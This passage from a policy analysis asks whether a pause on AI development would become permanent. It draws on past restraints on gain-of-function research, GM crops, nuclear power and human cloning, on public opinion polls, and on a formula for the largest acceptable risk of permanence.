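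This pause ended, but in May 2025 a presidential order told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* argues that pausing AI now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again later, and presents this as an advantage. The history of gain-of-function research is consistent with that claim, although the Covid-19 pandemic probably did more than the earlier pause to bring about the second one. If the argument is right, repeated pauses could add up to a very long one.

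From October 1998, enough European Union governments opposed new approvals of genetically modified crops to block them all, although the EU never passed a law against approving them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and the EU resumed approvals in May 2004, after adopting stricter labelling rules. But European farmers still grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Most of the halt's practical effect on farming has therefore lasted more than twenty-five years, even though the formal halt ended in less than six.

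One of the best-known estimates of the harm from such restraint concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculate that a decade of delay in India led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life. They assume that the rice was ready to plant and that regulation was the main obstacle. Other researchers blame much of the delay on the difficulty of breeding high-yielding varieties of Golden Rice, so regulation may have done much less harm than Wesseler and Zilberman calculate.

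Nuclear power is the most worrying case for the view that people will always return to a valuable technology. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators stopped licensing new plants for about a year. But they approved no construction of new reactors between 1978, the year before the accident, and 2012. Demand for electricity had slowed and construction had become very expensive, so utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Stricter safety rules after the accident added to the cost of plants still under construction, but no law imposed the long gap in approvals.

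Other countries went further. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors closed in 1990. When the government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94% of voters rejected it in a 2011 referendum, three months after the accident at Fukushima. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, and by the end of 2024 it had restarted 14 of the 54 it had before the accident. China built more than 50 reactors over the same period.

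Economists have estimated some of the costs of shutting down nuclear plants. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that replacing nuclear power mostly with coal cost Germany about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from air pollution, which caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) finds that higher electricity prices in Japan after the post-Fukushima shutdown led people to use less heating. It estimates that the resulting deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

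The American experience also supports part of wolajacy's argument about lost momentum. In 2012 regulators approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. The owners of the Summer plant abandoned theirs in 2017. The Vogtle reactors entered service about seven years late and cost more than twice as much as planned. Thirty years of little construction had left few companies and workers with recent experience of it. But utilities did eventually finish two of the four reactors, so construction was able to restart, though at great expense.

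The restraint on human reproductive cloning, which would create a baby with the same genes as an existing person, is the only one of the five still in force. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks, and dozens of countries have since outlawed it. A nonbinding United Nations declaration in 2005 called for a ban on all forms of human cloning. The United States still has no federal law against human cloning. Nobody has produced a verified human clone, even though Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

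Several of these bans began as temporary. In 1997, an American advisory commission recommended a law that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, but Congress never passed one. California did adopt a five-year moratorium that year, and in 2002 it made the ban on reproductive cloning permanent. Israel passed a five-year ban in 1999 and renewed it repeatedly. The expiry dates made legislators reconsider the bans, but they chose to keep them.

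Governments have had little reason to lift bans on human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so the same technique would have put mothers and babies in great danger, and very few people want a clone when fertility clinics offer safer ways to have a child. Grace could therefore accept this example without giving up her argument. The bans have lasted while little seemed to be at stake, though nobody has a good estimate of what was lost because of them.

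### What five cases can and cannot tell us

These cases show that legislators sometimes make temporary bans permanent, and that informal restraint can last for decades without any law. They also suggest that a pause is more likely to end soon if the people who start it want the work to continue and agree on how to resume it. A restraint may last much longer if it follows a public disaster or if the public sees little benefit in the technology.

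Five past restraints are too few to show how likely an AI pause is to become permanent. Even if all five had ended and were a random sample of past restraints, the true chance of permanence could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would end about one time in twenty. To rule out a chance above 5% with the same confidence, historians would need 59 restraints that all ended. Five cases therefore can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, a difference that matters a great deal for the decision.

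Writers on AI discuss cases such as Asilomar and nuclear power because they already know how those cases turned out, so the examples are not a random sample. Some restraints may have worked so well that the technology never developed far enough for historians to notice, which would make permanent pauses seem rarer than they are. Very short pauses that caused no trouble are also easy to forget, which would make permanent ones seem more common. There is no obvious way to correct for either bias.

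AI is also far more commercially attractive than any of these technologies were when people restrained them. More than a billion people use it, and some of the world's richest companies depend on it. Utilities could use coal and gas instead of nuclear power, and farmers could plant ordinary seeds, but nothing could replace superintelligence if it can do what its supporters hope. These differences should make an AI pause harder to begin and maintain.

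Other differences, however, suggest that a pause on AI could be harder to end. Nobody restrained cloning or maize for fear of human extinction, and that fear might be much harder to dispel. Countries that gave up nuclear power could watch others use it safely, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence would prevent any such examples. The closest historical comparison might be a global treaty against a highly profitable technology, and none of these cases involved one.

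### Public opinion as a source of pressure

A lasting stigma would need public support, and many Americans are already uneasy about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

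The polls are only weak evidence about whether a pause would become permanent. Amodei also thinks AI is moving too fast, but he opposes even a temporary pause. The polls measure unease about the current pace, and people might feel differently after several years of a pause, especially if a relative had a disease that AI might have helped to cure. Public opinion has shifted on nuclear power, which 44% of Americans favoured in 2016 and 61% in 2025, according to Gallup.

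A worldwide ban would also depend on people outside the United States. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. If governments follow these attitudes, a strict ban would be more likely in some regions than in others, and competition from regions without a ban would make it less likely to last.

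### How much risk of permanence is acceptable

Since nobody can measure the chance of permanence, it is more useful to ask how large a chance a given safety gain would justify. In the report's test, the highest acceptable chance is

q = 1 − 1 / [(1 + D/p) × (1 − bT)]

where, as before, p is the chance of a good outcome without the pause, D the safety gain, b the yearly background risk and T the years of delay. This leaves out lost resources and any other lasting limit. The table applies it to a five-year pause with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

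| Chance of a good outcome without the pause | Pause adds 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 16% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 5.4% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.5% | not possible |

Someone who agrees with wolajacy that a pause would almost certainly become permanent should reject every pause in the table. Someone who agrees with Grace that the chance is "low" should accept many of them, but which ones depends on how low it is. Even a 3% chance of permanence would be too high for a pause that raises the chance of success only from 80% to 82%.

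The test counts a permanent pause as a total loss, so it matters whether a pause is endless or only very long. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a century-long pause loses about 9% more of the future's expected value than a five-year pause. In the running example, the chance of a century-long pause would have to be about 60% to cancel the benefit, even if the extra 95 years did nothing for safety. On the impersonal view, a pause as long as America's 34-year gap in reactor permits would therefore be a serious loss but far short of a catastrophe.

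For people alive today, a pause that outlasts them is effectively permanent. If superintelligence would prevent ordinary deaths, the highest acceptable chance of a permanent pause in the running example falls from 5.4% to about 1.5%, and that chance has to include pauses that last a lifetime. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore worry much more about the history of nuclear power and cloning than someone who also counts future generations.

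Regular reviews could make a pause less likely to become permanent, provided that renewal isn't automatic. Suppose a pause expires every five years and legislators have the same chance of renewing it each time. If that chance is 85%, the pause has about a 5% chance of surviving the 19 reviews needed to last a century. If it is 50%, the pause has about a one in 500,000 chance. But real decisions aren't independent, because the stigma or political coalition that leads to one renewal may well lead to the next, as the renewals of Israel's cloning ban suggest.

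The acceptable chance of a pause becoming permanent also depends on who pauses. A leading company that stops for a month might lower the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the pause would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 0.7%. The true chance is probably far lower, because the company would have no reason to keep pausing once a rival caught up. A ten-year global ban would have to reduce the risk much more. If the ban had a 2% chance of becoming permanent, a launch risk of 20% would have to fall by about 1.3% a year to justify it. If that chance were 10%, the risk would have to fall by about 6.5% a year, which would roughly halve it over the decade.
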